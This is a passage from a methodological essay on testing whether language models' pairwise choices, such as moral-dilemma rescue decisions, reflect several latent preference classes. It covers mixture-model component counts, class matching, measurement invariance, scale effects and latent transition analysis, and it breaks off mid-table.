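Two equal shares give a count of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give 1.4. The count depends only on the shares, so two components with identical utilities would still count as two. These are the average counts, with an asterisk where the fit failed at least one of the convergence checks:

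| Respondent | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
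| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The number of components for a given model evidently varies by task. Gemma 4 31B has one ordering for moral dilemmas and about three for jokes, while Qwen 3.6 35B shows the opposite pattern. Four of the 29 fits converged poorly, including the one with the highest count for jokes. The reported 95% intervals are very narrow, such as 4.86 to 4.91 for DeepSeek-R1 on moral dilemmas, but they are calculated on the assumption that the mixture model is correct.

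### What the components look like

The human choices on moral dilemmas split into three components. In the largest, with a share of 59%, people protect children and pregnant women and sacrifice executives and criminals. In the second, with 26%, they protect doctors, executives and other high-status people who obey the law. The third has the remaining 15%. Gemma 4 has a single ordering, which resembles that of the largest human component (rank correlation 0.68) and is unrelated to that of the third.

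Gemma 3 12B is harder to interpret. It has two components of similar size, and in one of them the model saves pregnant women but sacrifices children in strollers. The model's overall ranking is almost unrelated to Gemma 4's, with a correlation of 0.06.

Overall rankings can also hide similarities and differences between two models' components. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS rank the pedestrians differently overall but have some similar components, while Qwen 3.6 and GPT-OSS have similar overall rankings but some components that differ.

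The factual tasks show that a component need not be a set of values. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1's largest component ranks Denver 41st of the 50 cities, and two others, with shares of 29% and 12%, rank it third. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion because the errors concentrate on particular items. They interpret the components in the moral and joke tasks as competing values, but the fitting procedure is the same in all four tasks, and a model could be just as confused about what a particular joke means.

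### Evidence for more than one ordering

Held-out predictions provide the best support for the mixture. Chawla and colleagues divided the 1,225 pairs into five groups, fitted the model to four of them and predicted the choices in the fifth. They held out whole pairs, so extra parameters could not improve the predictions by fitting those pairs. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ordering, with or without the coin-toss term.

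The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for city populations and jokes. Yet four of the seven models had effective counts above 2 for city populations, and OLMo 3 had 4.86. The extra components did little to improve predictions there, so the counts are weak evidence of several orderings.

Chawla and colleagues also checked whether their method could recover components built into simulated data. They report good recovery for up to four components and worse recovery for five, though the simulations they describe in detail used one, two, three or five. With five, the estimated utilities still correlated at 0.95 with the true ones, and most of the error was in the smallest components. Recovery failed when coin tosses dominated the choices and when many components had similar utilities.

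These simulations do not cover the highest counts in the table. DeepSeek-R1's count of 4.89 on moral dilemmas is close to the maximum of 5, so its five components have nearly equal shares, and recovery gets worse at five components. The count might have been higher if the limit had been higher. The simulated data also came from the mixture model itself, so the simulations show that the method works if the model is right. A more demanding test would generate choices from a single ordering with some other irregularity and check whether the method still found one component.

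The prior may also affect the number of classes. Chawla and colleagues fixed γ, using values of 0.1 and 0.5 in their simulations. With 9,800 comparisons, one for each pair and condition, and no limit on the number of components, the expected number of occupied components under the prior would be about two at 0.1 and five or six at 0.5, though most would be small.

### Can pairwise choices identify the components?

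Different sets of orderings can produce the same pairwise choices. Li and colleagues give an example with four items. Suppose half the choices follow the order A, B, C, D and half follow B, A, D, C. Then A beats B half the time, C beats D half the time, and A and B always beat C and D. An even split between the orders A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D would give the same results. To tell the two pairs of orders apart, the analyst has to know whether the order that puts A above B also puts C above D, and separate comparisons cannot show this. Asking both questions in one session could show it, if the session stayed in the same class for both answers.

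Components are easier to recover with noisy choices and more items, because each component must predict all 1,225 pairs from a single set of 50 utilities. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reports that two components can almost always be recovered from complete comparisons of five or more items. "Almost always" means that the exceptions have measure zero, like a line drawn on a plane, a property that *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) calls generic identifiability. Many other cases remain open, so the argument for component counts well above two rests mainly on simulations.

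In Li and colleagues' simulations, a small language model trained on pairwise comparisons sorted them into classes no better than chance when there were three or four classes. This is consistent with the good recovery that Chawla and colleagues found, since utilities can be estimated from many comparisons even when no single one can be classified. But it does mean that the class of an individual comparison in their data cannot be determined. The mixture also cannot link a component to a particular prompt, because it redraws the component for every comparison and so uses only the number of times each item beat each other item, pooled over prompts.

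### Violations that the mixture does not explain

Eight of the 28 combinations of model and task have an effective count of 1.00 even though their choices significantly violate strong stochastic transitivity. A single component cannot produce such violations except by chance, so something else must have caused them, and it could also contribute to the violations in the other combinations. For Gemma 4, within a fixed prompt and order, the average shortfall was typically 3.3 percentage points more than expected by chance on moral dilemmas, where it has one component, but only 1.1 points more on jokes, where it has about three.

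One possible cause is the letters that label the options. According to the published procedure, the program draws two random letters for each pair of items and keeps them through every prompt, order and repetition. If a language model tends to answer with some letters more than others, it will be biased toward the same item every time it compares the two. Because the letters differ from pair to pair, these biases would not fit any single ordering of the items. Repeating the test within a fixed prompt and order would not reveal them. But they would also be unpredictable for held-out pairs, so they could explain the violations but not the better predictions. Drawing new letters for every query would remove the problem.

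Correlated noise is another possibility, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot separate it from multiple components. If two pedestrians are both children, for example, a random shift in how much weight the AI system gives to age will affect both. They also mention comparisons along several dimensions. A system that chooses by age when the ages are far apart, and otherwise by whether the pedestrian is crossing legally, can choose in cycles while following one fixed rule. Both explanations could also account for some of the better predictions, because they involve features that many pairs share.

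Finally, they say their components lack independent validation and suggest looking for the components in the models' written reasoning or internal activations. The case for two orderings would be much stronger if vulnerability appeared in a model's reasoning before the choices that fit one component, and social status appeared before those that fit another.

### The single-utility alternative

Mazeika and colleagues explain varying choices with one utility function, but their model is more flexible than the single orderings that Chawla and colleagues tested. Each option has its own average utility μ and its own amount of noise σ:

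$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi(\Delta/s),\qquad \Delta=\mu_x-\mu_y,\qquad s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$$

Here Δ is the gap between the average utilities, s is the combined noise of the two options, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and they include this model among those they reject. The transitivity claim is true only if the noise is the same for every option. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The chooser then picks y over z 76% of the time but x over z only 63% of the time, which violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the chooser has a single utility function.

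In the unequal-noise model, the option with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time, so a true cycle of majority choices, like the one in GPT-OSS, would count against the model. But that cycle is one of 19,600 triples, and we can't tell from the average shortfall how many of the others are cycles. A direct test would fit both the mixture and the unequal-noise model to the same choices and compare how well they predict held-out pairs. Chawla and colleagues compared their mixture only with Bradley–Terry models, in which all items have equal noise.

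Mazeika and colleagues also show how a 50% result can arise without two classes. They asked GPT-4o whether it would rather receive $3,000 or a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. When the amount was $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car. They interpret the constant "A" as expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turned such answers into even splits, and the single-utility model then predicted held-out choices better. An analyst who saw only the averages could mistake these even splits for evidence of two opposing classes of equal size.

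The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mazeika and colleagues found the fewest cycles in the largest language models, while Chawla and colleagues studied smaller models and different items. A model can also have a clear overall ranking even if a single Bradley–Terry ordering does not fit its choice probabilities. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Mazeika and colleagues found that average utilities remained highly correlated across changes in wording, option labels or language. This is evidence that the overall ordering is stable, but the averages are not enough to tell whether a minority class was stable too.

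### What Chawla and colleagues did not test

Chawla and colleagues fitted one mixture to each combination of model and task, pooling the answers to all four prompts. They showed that violations occur under every prompt, but did not show that the same components appear under each one. Each task had its own items, so they could not check whether a component of Gemma 4's joke preferences has a counterpart in its moral preferences. They also used only one released version of each model, so they did not test whether any component would survive further training.

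An analyst could run a first retest on their data, without any new queries, by fitting the mixture separately to the answers from each prompt and checking whether the vulnerability-first and status-first orderings, or any others, appeared every time. The utilities from separate fits would never match exactly, so the analyst would first need a rule for deciding when two components are the same.

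## Testing whether two fitted classes are the same class

Class numbers are arbitrary, so an analyst with two fits first has to work out which new class corresponds to which old one, and this is easy to get wrong. *Measurement Invariance*, an online tutorial, sorts American pupils into four classes by whether they agree with five statements about science, in grade 7 and again in grade 10. Its transition table labels class 1 "anti-science" and shows 27% of its pupils staying in it. But by the estimates on the same page, 67% of class 1 enjoy science. Class 2 contains the pupils who reject nearly every statement, and 56% of them stay in their class.

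### Matching classes by profile

Chawla and colleagues compared the components of different language models using Spearman correlation, which depends only on how two sets of utilities rank the same items. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The same measure can compare components from two occasions if both used the same items.

In a constructed example, an experimenter has found a child-first class, a number-first class and a law-first class, which saves whoever was crossing legally. A retest with the same items produces three classes that the software calls A, B and C. The correlations between old and new profiles are:

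| Old class | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-first | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Number-first | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Law-first | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

An analyst who takes the best match first will pair child-first with A, then law-first with C. That leaves number-first with B, and their correlation of only 0.30 makes it look as if the number-first class has disappeared. The three correlations add up to 1.90. Pairing child-first with B and number-first with A instead raises the total to 2.35 and gives every old class a close counterpart.

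The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the matching with the highest total. It starts from dissimilarities, here 1 minus the correlation. It subtracts the smallest entry in each row from that row, then the smallest entry in each column from that column:

| Old class | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-first | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Number-first | 0 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Law-first | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |

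A complete matching uses exactly one entry from every row and every column, so the subtractions lower all matchings by the same amount and cannot change which is best. No entry is negative, so a matching made entirely of zeros must be the best one. Here that matching pairs number-first with A, child-first with B and law-first with C. If the zeros did not allow a complete matching, the algorithm would keep adjusting rows and columns until they did. With three classes there are only six matchings, so a computer could try them all, but with ten there are 3.6 million.

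The algorithm returns a matching even when the classes are unrelated. For three unrelated classes and ten items, the best matching has an average correlation of about 0.2, because it is the best of six possible matchings. To estimate the correlation expected by chance, the analyst can shuffle the items in one set of profiles and redo the matching many times. It also helps to decide, before the retest, the minimum correlation that counts as a match.

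When both occasions use the same prompts, matching the classes that share the most members biases the result toward stable membership. In the earlier case, all hundred opening prompts changed class. Matching by members would pair the old child-first class with the new number-first class, and we would wrongly count every prompt as having stayed.

### When the numbers of classes differ

If the retest finds four classes instead of three, the analyst can add an empty row to the table, and the new class matched to that row has no old counterpart. What this means depends on why the number of classes changed, and the simplest reason is sample size. With only twenty prompts in the rescue example, BIC barely distinguished two classes from one, so a smaller retest can miss a class that still exists. Both occasions should therefore have the same number of units and choices.

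A class may also have split. Suppose the child-first class used to save the child with probability 0.8, and the retest finds two equally large classes with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, which average to the old profile. Either the class divided between the tests, or the new data were good enough to reveal a division that already existed. Fitting four classes to the old data would help to distinguish these explanations. If a class is missing from the retest, the analyst can add its old profile to the model for the new data, hold that profile fixed and estimate only the class's share. A share close to zero with a narrow interval is evidence that the class has gone, while a wide interval means the retest was too small to tell.

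In the dissertation *Misspecification of longitudinal measurement invariance within the latent transition analysis framework*, Talley simulated classes that merge or split over time, then fitted models that assumed the same number of classes on every occasion. These models could get both the number and the type of classes completely wrong. Talley recommends counting the classes separately on each occasion and, if the counts differ, using a transition model that allows different numbers. In *Latent transition analysis with Auxiliary Variables*, Nylund-Gibson, Arch and Carter (2026) are stricter and say the analyst should stop if the counts differ, because measurement invariance is not plausible. Stopping is sensible if the aim is to treat the whole set of classes as unchanged, but three of four classes could still have persisted.

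### The invariance test

Matched classes can still differ in detail. The invariance test checks whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. Nylund-Gibson and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Fit each occasion separately, choose the number of classes and check that they correspond.
2. Fit all the occasions in one model that gives each class a separate profile on each occasion. Leave out transitions for now.
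3. Fit the same model again, but hold each class's profile equal on all occasions.
4. Compare the two fits.

The second model can never fit better than the first, because it is a special case of it. The likelihood ratio statistic measures how much worse it fits:

$$LR=2\,(\ell_{\text{free}}-\ell_{\text{equal}})$$

Here ℓ is each model's maximum log-likelihood. If the profiles are equal, LR should approximately follow a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the difference in the number of parameters between the two models.

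In the rescue example, suppose the memberships are known. The fifty child-first prompts give 200 answers on each occasion. If the language model saves the child in 160 of them the first time and in 120 a month later, the free model fits rates of 0.8 and 0.6 for the child-first class, while the equal model fits 0.7 on both occasions. The number-first class stays at 0.3. LR is then 19.3. The equal model has two fewer parameters, one for each class, so values above 6.0 are significant at the 5% level. The BIC penalty for two parameters with a hundred prompts is 9.2, so BIC also supports free profiles. LR would be smaller if the analyst had to infer the memberships.

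If the child-first probability had fallen only to 0.75, LR would be 1.4 and the test would not detect the drift. With ten thousand prompts, the same drift would give an LR of 144, and both criteria would reject equal profiles. Running ten thousand prompts is much easier than recruiting ten thousand people, so nearly any drift can become statistically significant in experiments on language models. An experimenter should therefore decide in advance how large a change in choice probability would matter, and report the size of the change along with the test.

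The criteria agree in one analysis of pupils' attitudes and disagree in another. In *Measurement Invariance*, the free model has 55 parameters and the equal model has 35. The likelihood ratio statistic, corrected for non-standard data, is 17.4 on 20 degrees of freedom (p = 0.62), and BIC is lower for equal profiles by 139, so both criteria support invariance. *LTA with Measurement Invariance* covers three grades and ten statements about mathematics and science. Its likelihood ratio test rejects equal profiles with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰, but BIC is lower for equal profiles by 187. The Akaike information criterion, whose penalty is 2 per parameter compared with about 7.6 for BIC here, is lower for free profiles by 257.

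Nylund-Gibson and colleagues, whose article that page accompanies, treat the classes as the same in all three grades because their shapes remained stable. They warn that holding profiles equal can violate the assumptions behind the chi-square distribution, which may make the likelihood ratio test too sensitive. They also cite simulations by Finch, in which BIC and similar criteria did not reliably detect whether profiles were equal. A bootstrapped version of the likelihood ratio test did much better. It simulates many data sets from the equal-profile model, fits both models to each, and checks how often the simulated likelihood ratio exceeds the one from the real data. Common software for analyzing human questionnaires does not make this easy, but someone who already writes code to query language models can program it.

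### Full, partial and failed invariance

If equal profiles fit well enough, invariance is full. The child-first and number-first classes then mean the same thing on both occasions, so the transition matrix describes real movement of prompts between them.

Under partial invariance, most items keep their profile but a few do not. Suppose eleven of twelve dilemmas give the same choice probabilities as before, but a rewording of the twelfth makes the language model more likely to save the child in every class. The analyst can estimate separate probabilities for the twelfth dilemma on each occasion and keep the other dilemmas' probabilities equal across occasions. Those eleven dilemmas then define the classes, and transitions still describe movement between them. The analyst should report which dilemma changed and should not use its old probabilities to predict new choices. A change that affects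 only one class is more worrying, because the class itself may have changed.

If invariance fails, a transition matrix can still be computed, but its rows and columns refer to different sets of classes. One could say that 70% of the prompts from the old child-first class are now in class A, but not that 70% stayed child-first. Nylund-Gibson and colleagues suggest testing neighbouring occasions in pairs, since the profiles may hold from the first occasion to the second and change only at the third.

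Masyn noted in *Measurement invariance in multiple-group latent class analysis and latent transition analysis* (2018) that there was little evidence on which procedure best detects changed profiles. Ignoring such changes can make prompts seem to switch classes when they haven't. Suppose that the child-first class's probability drops from 0.8 to 0.6, no prompt changes class, and the analyst holds the two classes' profiles at 0.8 and 0.3. The best-fitting share of the child-first class then falls from 50% to about 26%, so about a quarter of the prompts seem to have left it.

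*Investigating The Impacts Of Longitudinal Measurement Non-Invariance In Latent Transition Analysis*, a dissertation from April 2026, studied this error in 456 simulated conditions. According to a conference abstract for the project, the simulated populations had three classes on three occasions, with six yes-or-no items each time. The conditions varied the sample size, how distinct the classes were, and how many items changed and by how much. The study analysed each data set in three ways.

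| Model | Result when some items had changed |
|---|---|
| All profiles equal | Biased profiles, class shares and transition probabilities, with confidence intervals that missed the true values |
| All profiles free | No systematic bias, but imprecise estimates, and sometimes no unique solution, in small samples or with indistinct classes |
| Only the changed items free | No systematic bias and little loss of precision |

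The bias was worst when large changes coincided with indistinct classes. The likelihood ratio test was a poor safeguard because it often missed changes that were mild or occurred in small samples. The dissertation recommends partial invariance when profiles have changed, but its partial model already specified which items had changed. A real analyst has to find those items in the same data and will sometimes free the wrong ones, so the results for that model are a best case.

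### Scale and preference

A class can fail the invariance test without any change in what it prefers. Suppose the language model answers with a single token and the experimenter doubles the sampling temperature. This halves every utility difference. The child-first class now saves the child with probability 0.67 instead of 0.8, and the number-first class with probability 0.40 instead of 0.3. Both profiles have moved towards 0.5, and a test with a large enough sample would reject the hypothesis that they are unchanged, though each class still prefers what it did before. Further training might instead increase every utility difference.

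Researchers who study human choices have the same problem. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes the argument that many apparent differences in taste are differences in scale, meaning that all of a person's preference weights are larger or smaller by the same factor because some people choose more randomly than others. A mixture model that ignores scale can fit two classes to people who have the same preferences but differ in how randomly they choose.

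Rank correlations avoid this problem because stretching utilities does not reorder them. They are therefore suitable for comparing the language models in Chawla and colleagues' study, each of which ran at its own default temperature. But rankings also hide real changes. If age once had slightly more weight than legality in a class and now has almost all the weight, the order of the two is the same.

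### The Swait–Louviere procedure

In 1993 Swait and Louviere proposed a way to separate changes in preferences from changes in scale. The analyst first fits the two data sets separately and plots one set of coefficients against the other. According to Tran, Maris and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal stability of preferences*, the points lie close to a straight line if the preferences are stable, and a slope other than 45 degrees means that the scale differs. A point far from the line belongs to an attribute whose importance has changed.

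This constructed example has one class and four attributes. For each attribute, the language model chooses 200 times between two pedestrians who differ only in that attribute. The attribute's coefficient is the logarithm of the odds that the model saves the first kind of pedestrian.

| Attribute | First test | Retest 1 | Retest 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child rather than adult | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pregnant rather than not | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
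| Crossing legally rather than illegally | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| High rather than low status | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

In retest 1, all four points lie on a line through the origin with a slope of 0.5. In retest 2, three points lie on that line and the point for status is far below it, because the language model now sacrifices high-status pedestrians.

The plot gives no significance level, so the analyst also runs a likelihood-ratio (LR) test. It compares the separate fits, which have eight coefficients in total, with a pooled fit that has one set of four coefficients and a fifth parameter for the relative scale. *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?* explains that the usual method is to fix the scale at 1 in one data set and estimate it in the other. For retest 1, the pooled fit is as good as the separate fits, so LR is zero. For retest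 2, LR is about 25 on three degrees of freedom, where anything above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level, so the preferences have changed.

If the preferences pass, the analyst pools again with the scale held equal too. For retest 1 this gives an LR of about 23 on one degree of freedom, which shows that the scale changed. The order matters because an analyst who went straight from separate fits to a pooled fit with everything equal would get the same 23 on four degrees of freedom, which would still be significant and would look like evidence of changed preferences. Tran and colleagues' pooled model also held the scale equal, so its rejection alone does not show that preferences changed, though they separately found only minor differences in scale.

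*Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* uses the better version of the test. It compares the early, middle and late parts of a survey with a pooled model that lets scale differ between them. A falling scale would suggest that respondents were getting tired, while a significant test result would suggest that their preferences had changed. The same comparison would suit a language model that answers many dilemmas in one long session.

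If the test rejects equal preferences, the scale is no longer well defined. *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* reports a test statistic of 44.47 for the difference in preferences between respondents in South Africa and Zimbabwe, which ruled out testing whether their scales differed.

For a mixture, the procedure adds a third model between free and equal profiles. In this model each class keeps its preferences, but all its utilities may be multiplied by a single factor. A change of temperature should change the utilities of every class by the same factor, so if only the child-first class became noisier, temperature is probably not the reason. If a language model instead starts to pick at random in a fifth of its answers, large coefficients shrink by a larger factor than small ones. A coefficient of 4.6 falls to 2.1 but one of 0.41 only to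 0.32, so the points in the plot follow a curve instead of a line.

### Anchors

If some preferences have changed, the unchanged ones can still serve as anchors for estimating the scale. In retest 2, the first three attributes all imply that the scale halved, and relative to them, status has reversed. But the choices alone do not show which attributes are stable.

Suppose the first three coefficients had halved while status stayed at 0.4. The scale might have halved while status became twice as important, or the scale might have stayed the same while the other three attributes became half as important. Both descriptions give exactly the same choice probabilities, so no test on these data could decide between them. Most analysts would prefer the first because it involves fewer changes, and a known change of temperature would support it.

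The choice of anchor therefore matters. *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research* compared Scotland and Sweden and had to assume that one attribute mattered equally in both countries. It chose one whose coefficients did not differ significantly in a model with equal scales. In the example just given, that rule would choose status, and the analyst would conclude that the other three preferences had weakened. Small coefficients are also likely to pass such a test, because even halving them makes little difference, and they provide the least information about scale. Using several anchors with large coefficients, chosen before the retest, is safer. A single anchor cannot be checked, because any change in it looks like a change of scale.

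### Two tasks with no items in common

All these methods need something that appears on both occasions, but nothing does in Chawla and colleagues' tasks. Each component has utilities either for jokes or for pedestrians, so the two lists of utilities cannot be correlated.

One solution is to describe the items by attributes that both tasks share. The utility of an option is then a weighted sum,

$$u(x)=\sum_a \beta_a x_a$$

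where xₐ says whether, or how much, the option has attribute a, and βₐ is the weight a class gives to it. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) fits a model of this form to language models' choices between immigrants and to people's choices in an earlier experiment. If a rescue task and a hospital task both vary people's ages, social status and respect for the law, each class has a weight for each attribute in both tasks. The analyst can match classes by these weights and apply the Swait–Louviere procedure to them.

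Attributes are usually far fewer than items, which makes chance agreement more likely. Four attributes have only 24 possible orders. If two tasks each have three unrelated classes, there are nine pairs to compare, and at least one pair will have the same order about a third of the time. An attribute can also mean different things in different tasks. Age may stand for vulnerability in a traffic accident and for life expectancy in a hospital, so a class's weight on age could change between tasks even if the underlying preference stays the same.

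The other solution is to use anchor items. The experimenter adds the same ten rescue dilemmas to both tasks, matches the classes on those ten, and uses them to fix the scale. The anchors have to separate the classes, since a dilemma that all classes answer alike cannot identify any of them. The anchor answers also have to come from the same units as the new choices. For example, each opening prompt could lead to separate branches, some with anchor dilemmas and some with hospital cases, so that answers in one branch can't be copied into another. If the classes' response profiles on the anchors stay the same, the experimenter knows that the old classes are present and can see what their members choose in the hospital cases.

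Jokes and pedestrians have no obvious attributes in common. Anchor dilemmas could still show that, under the prompts in the child-first class, the system also prefers a certain kind of joke. That would link class membership in the two tasks, but a preference for puns is a different profile from a preference for saving children, and a prompt that mentions a kindergarten might produce both.

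## Estimating how often members change class

Once the classes on two occasions match and their profiles are close enough to treat as equal, an analyst can ask how many units stayed in the same class. The obvious method is to assign each unit to its most likely class on each occasion and count how many assignments agree. Lund and Ritz (2025), in *Flexible and modular latent transition analysis*, do essentially this for 377 Swiss school pupils surveyed twice, a year apart. They predict each pupil's assigned well-being class in the second year from the one assigned in the first, and 67% of the high class appear to stay in it. But some assignments are wrong, and most wrong assignments make a unit appear to have changed class.

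### Correcting for classification error

In a constructed example with two classes, the analyst assigns each opening prompt to the right class with probability c on each of two occasions, and errors on the two occasions are independent. If a prompt stays in its class, the two assignments agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability c² + (1−c)². With an accuracy of 85%, that is 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745, so about a quarter of the prompts would appear to have moved even if none had changed class.

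If a prompt does change class, the assignments agree only when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2c(1−c), or 0.255. Let s be the proportion of prompts that truly stay. The observed agreement a is then

$$a=s\,[c^2+(1-c)^2]+(1-s)\,2c(1-c)$$

If 86% truly stay, a = 0.86 × 0.745 + 0.14 × 0.255 = 0.676, so only about 68% appear to. The two probabilities in the formula differ by (2c−1)², and solving for s gives

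$$s=\frac{a-2c(1-c)}{(2c-1)^2}$$

Putting in 0.676 returns 0.86.

The estimated share of prompts that stayed in the same class depends heavily on the classification accuracy, c. If the observed agreement is 67.6%, the estimate is 99% when c is 80%, 86% when c is 85%, and 78% when c is 90%. Since c can't be observed, it is usually estimated by averaging the larger posterior membership probability over all prompts, which is right only if the mixture model is right.

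Dividing by (2c−1)² also magnifies sampling error. With a hundred prompts, the 95% interval for the observed agreement extends about nine percentage points either way. At 85% accuracy, the correction roughly doubles that margin to 19 points, so the interval for s runs from 67% to beyond 100%. At 60% accuracy, the correction would multiply the error by 25 and be useless.

The formula also fails if the errors are not independent. For example, the same 15% of prompts might go to the wrong class every time because each contains a phrase that sways the language model in particular dilemmas. Two identical errors cancel out, so the observed agreement equals the true proportion that stayed. If the true proportion is 70%, the formula returns 91%. An analyst would recognize a result above 100% as an error, but 91% looks plausible. Reusing the same dilemmas makes these repeated errors more likely.

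### Agreement beyond chance

Some agreement is due to chance even when every assignment is correct. If one class holds 90% of the prompts and each prompt's class is redrawn at random every month, 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of prompts will be in the same class both times. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 for comparing two raters, measures agreement beyond this level:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

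Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and p₁ₖ and p₂ₖ are the proportions assigned to class k on the two occasions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In the 90–10 case, 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. In the earlier table where all hundred prompts switched between two equal classes, kappa is −1.

Kappa does not correct for classification error. With two equal classes and the same accuracy for both, it works out as

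$$\kappa=(2s-1)(2c-1)^2$$

When classification is 85% accurate, kappa is 0.49 even if no member changes class, which a reader could easily mistake for mediocre stability. Correcting for classification error first and then for chance avoids this problem. If the first correction gives an estimate that 86% of members stay in their class, kappa is 0.72.

The probabilities in a transition matrix also need to be compared with chance. If a class contains 90% of the units, a 90% probability of staying in it is not evidence that membership is stable, because a unit whose class was redrawn at random each time would stay there just as often.

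### Latent transition analysis

Latent transition analysis (LTA) estimates movement without first assigning any unit to a class. It uses the three sets of parameters introduced earlier: initial shares πⱼ, class profiles Pₖ and transition probabilities qⱼₖ from class j to class k. With two occasions, the likelihood of unit i's choices is

$$L_i=\sum_{j}\sum_{k}\pi_j\,q_{jk}\prod_t P_j(y_{i1t})\prod_t P_k(y_{i2t})$$

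where y with subscripts i, 1 and t is the unit's choice in dilemma t on the first occasion, and the 2 marks the second. The sums cover every path that the unit could have taken through the classes.

Return to the rescue example, with equal initial shares and profiles of 0.8 and 0.3, and let 90% of each class stay from one month to the next. After one opening prompt, the language model saved the child in the first three dilemmas in the first month but only in the first dilemma a month later. Four paths could have led to these choices:

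| Path | Contribution to the likelihood | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Child-first both times | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1024 × 0.0064 | 17% |
| Child-first, then number-first | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1024 × 0.1029 | 31% |
| Number-first, then child-first | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.0189 × 0.0064 | 0.4% |
| Number-first both times | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.0189 × 0.1029 | 51% |

An analyst who classified each month separately would call the prompt child-first with 84% confidence, then number-first with 94% confidence, and record a move. Under LTA, the probability of a move is only 31%, because moves are rare. The most likely explanation is that the prompt was number-first all along and its first four answers were unusual. LTA estimates the 90% from all the prompts together, so the analyst does not have to assume it.

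Each further occasion adds another sum and another transition probability. If there are two classes, the number of possible paths doubles with each occasion, but the Baum–Welch algorithm, a form of EM, avoids listing them by working through the occasions in order.

*Random Intercept Latent Transition Analysis (RI-LTA) with {MplusAutomation}* (Garber, 2020) lists four common assumptions of LTA and notes that analysts can relax any of them. One is measurement invariance, which the analyst should already have tested. Stationarity means the same transition matrix applies between every pair of neighbouring occasions. First-order dependence means a unit's next class depends on its current class but not on earlier ones. Conditional independence means that once we know a unit's classes, knowing one of its choices doesn't help us predict another.

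Testing stationarity or first-order dependence takes at least three occasions. *A latent transition analysis of bullying and victimization*, a study of Chinese pupils in grades 4 to 6, tests stationarity by comparing a model with one transition matrix for both intervals against a model with two. It then tests first-order dependence by adding a direct effect of a pupil's grade 4 class on the grade 6 class.

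Conditional independence may fail whenever the experimenter repeats the same items. For example, an opening prompt about school buses might always make the language model save the child in the one dilemma that involves a bus, whichever class the prompt is in. Lee, Yoon and Hong (2026), in *A Comparison of LTA Models with and Without Residual Correlation*, simulated data in which repeated answers to the same item were correlated. A version of LTA that allowed for the correlation estimated transition probabilities better than the standard version, and the difference became prominent at correlations of 0.3 or more. Using new dilemmas on each occasion would avoid the problem, but the experimenter would then need another way to check that the profiles had stayed the same.

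LTA can also work with a single choice per occasion if there are enough occasions. The earlier comparison of the first, second and third choices in a session did this on a small scale. Wang, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the mean*, tried LTA on simulated people who each gave 44 stress ratings and belonged to one of three groups. It sorted them well when the groups were distinct, but put too many into one group when the groups overlapped more. Because each simulated person stayed in one group throughout, the study did not test how well LTA estimates how often people change groups.

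### Carrying classification error forward

LTA fits profiles and transitions together, which can be a drawback when an analyst wants to know what predicts a move between classes. Adding a predictor, such as whether an opening prompt mentions children, may change the classes themselves. Nylund-Gibson and colleagues therefore recommend methods that establish the classes before adding predictors, and they describe two.

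Both methods begin by fitting the classes on each occasion, with the profiles held at the values from the invariance test. The second step assigns every unit to its most likely class and estimates how often such assignments go wrong. Ma, Ushakova and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Joint and Stepwise Dynamic Cognitive Diagnostic Models*, give the estimator, which in the notation used here is

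$$M(r,s)=\frac{\sum_i \tau_{is}\,I(W_i=r)}{\sum_i \tau_{is}}$$

Wᵢ is the assigned class of unit i, I(Wᵢ = r) is 1 if that class is r and 0 otherwise, and τᵢₛ is the unit's posterior membership probability for class s. M(r, s) is therefore the estimated probability that a true member of class s ends up in class r. With four dilemmas per prompt, the rescue example gives:

| | Truly child-first | Truly number-first |
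|---|---|---|
| Assigned to child-first | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Assigned to number-first | 0.18 | 0.92 |

The error rates are unequal, so the simple formula for s no longer applies. If 90% of the prompts in each class truly stay, the assignments of a hundred prompts will on average look like this:

| | Then assigned to child-first | Then assigned to number-first |
|---|---|---|
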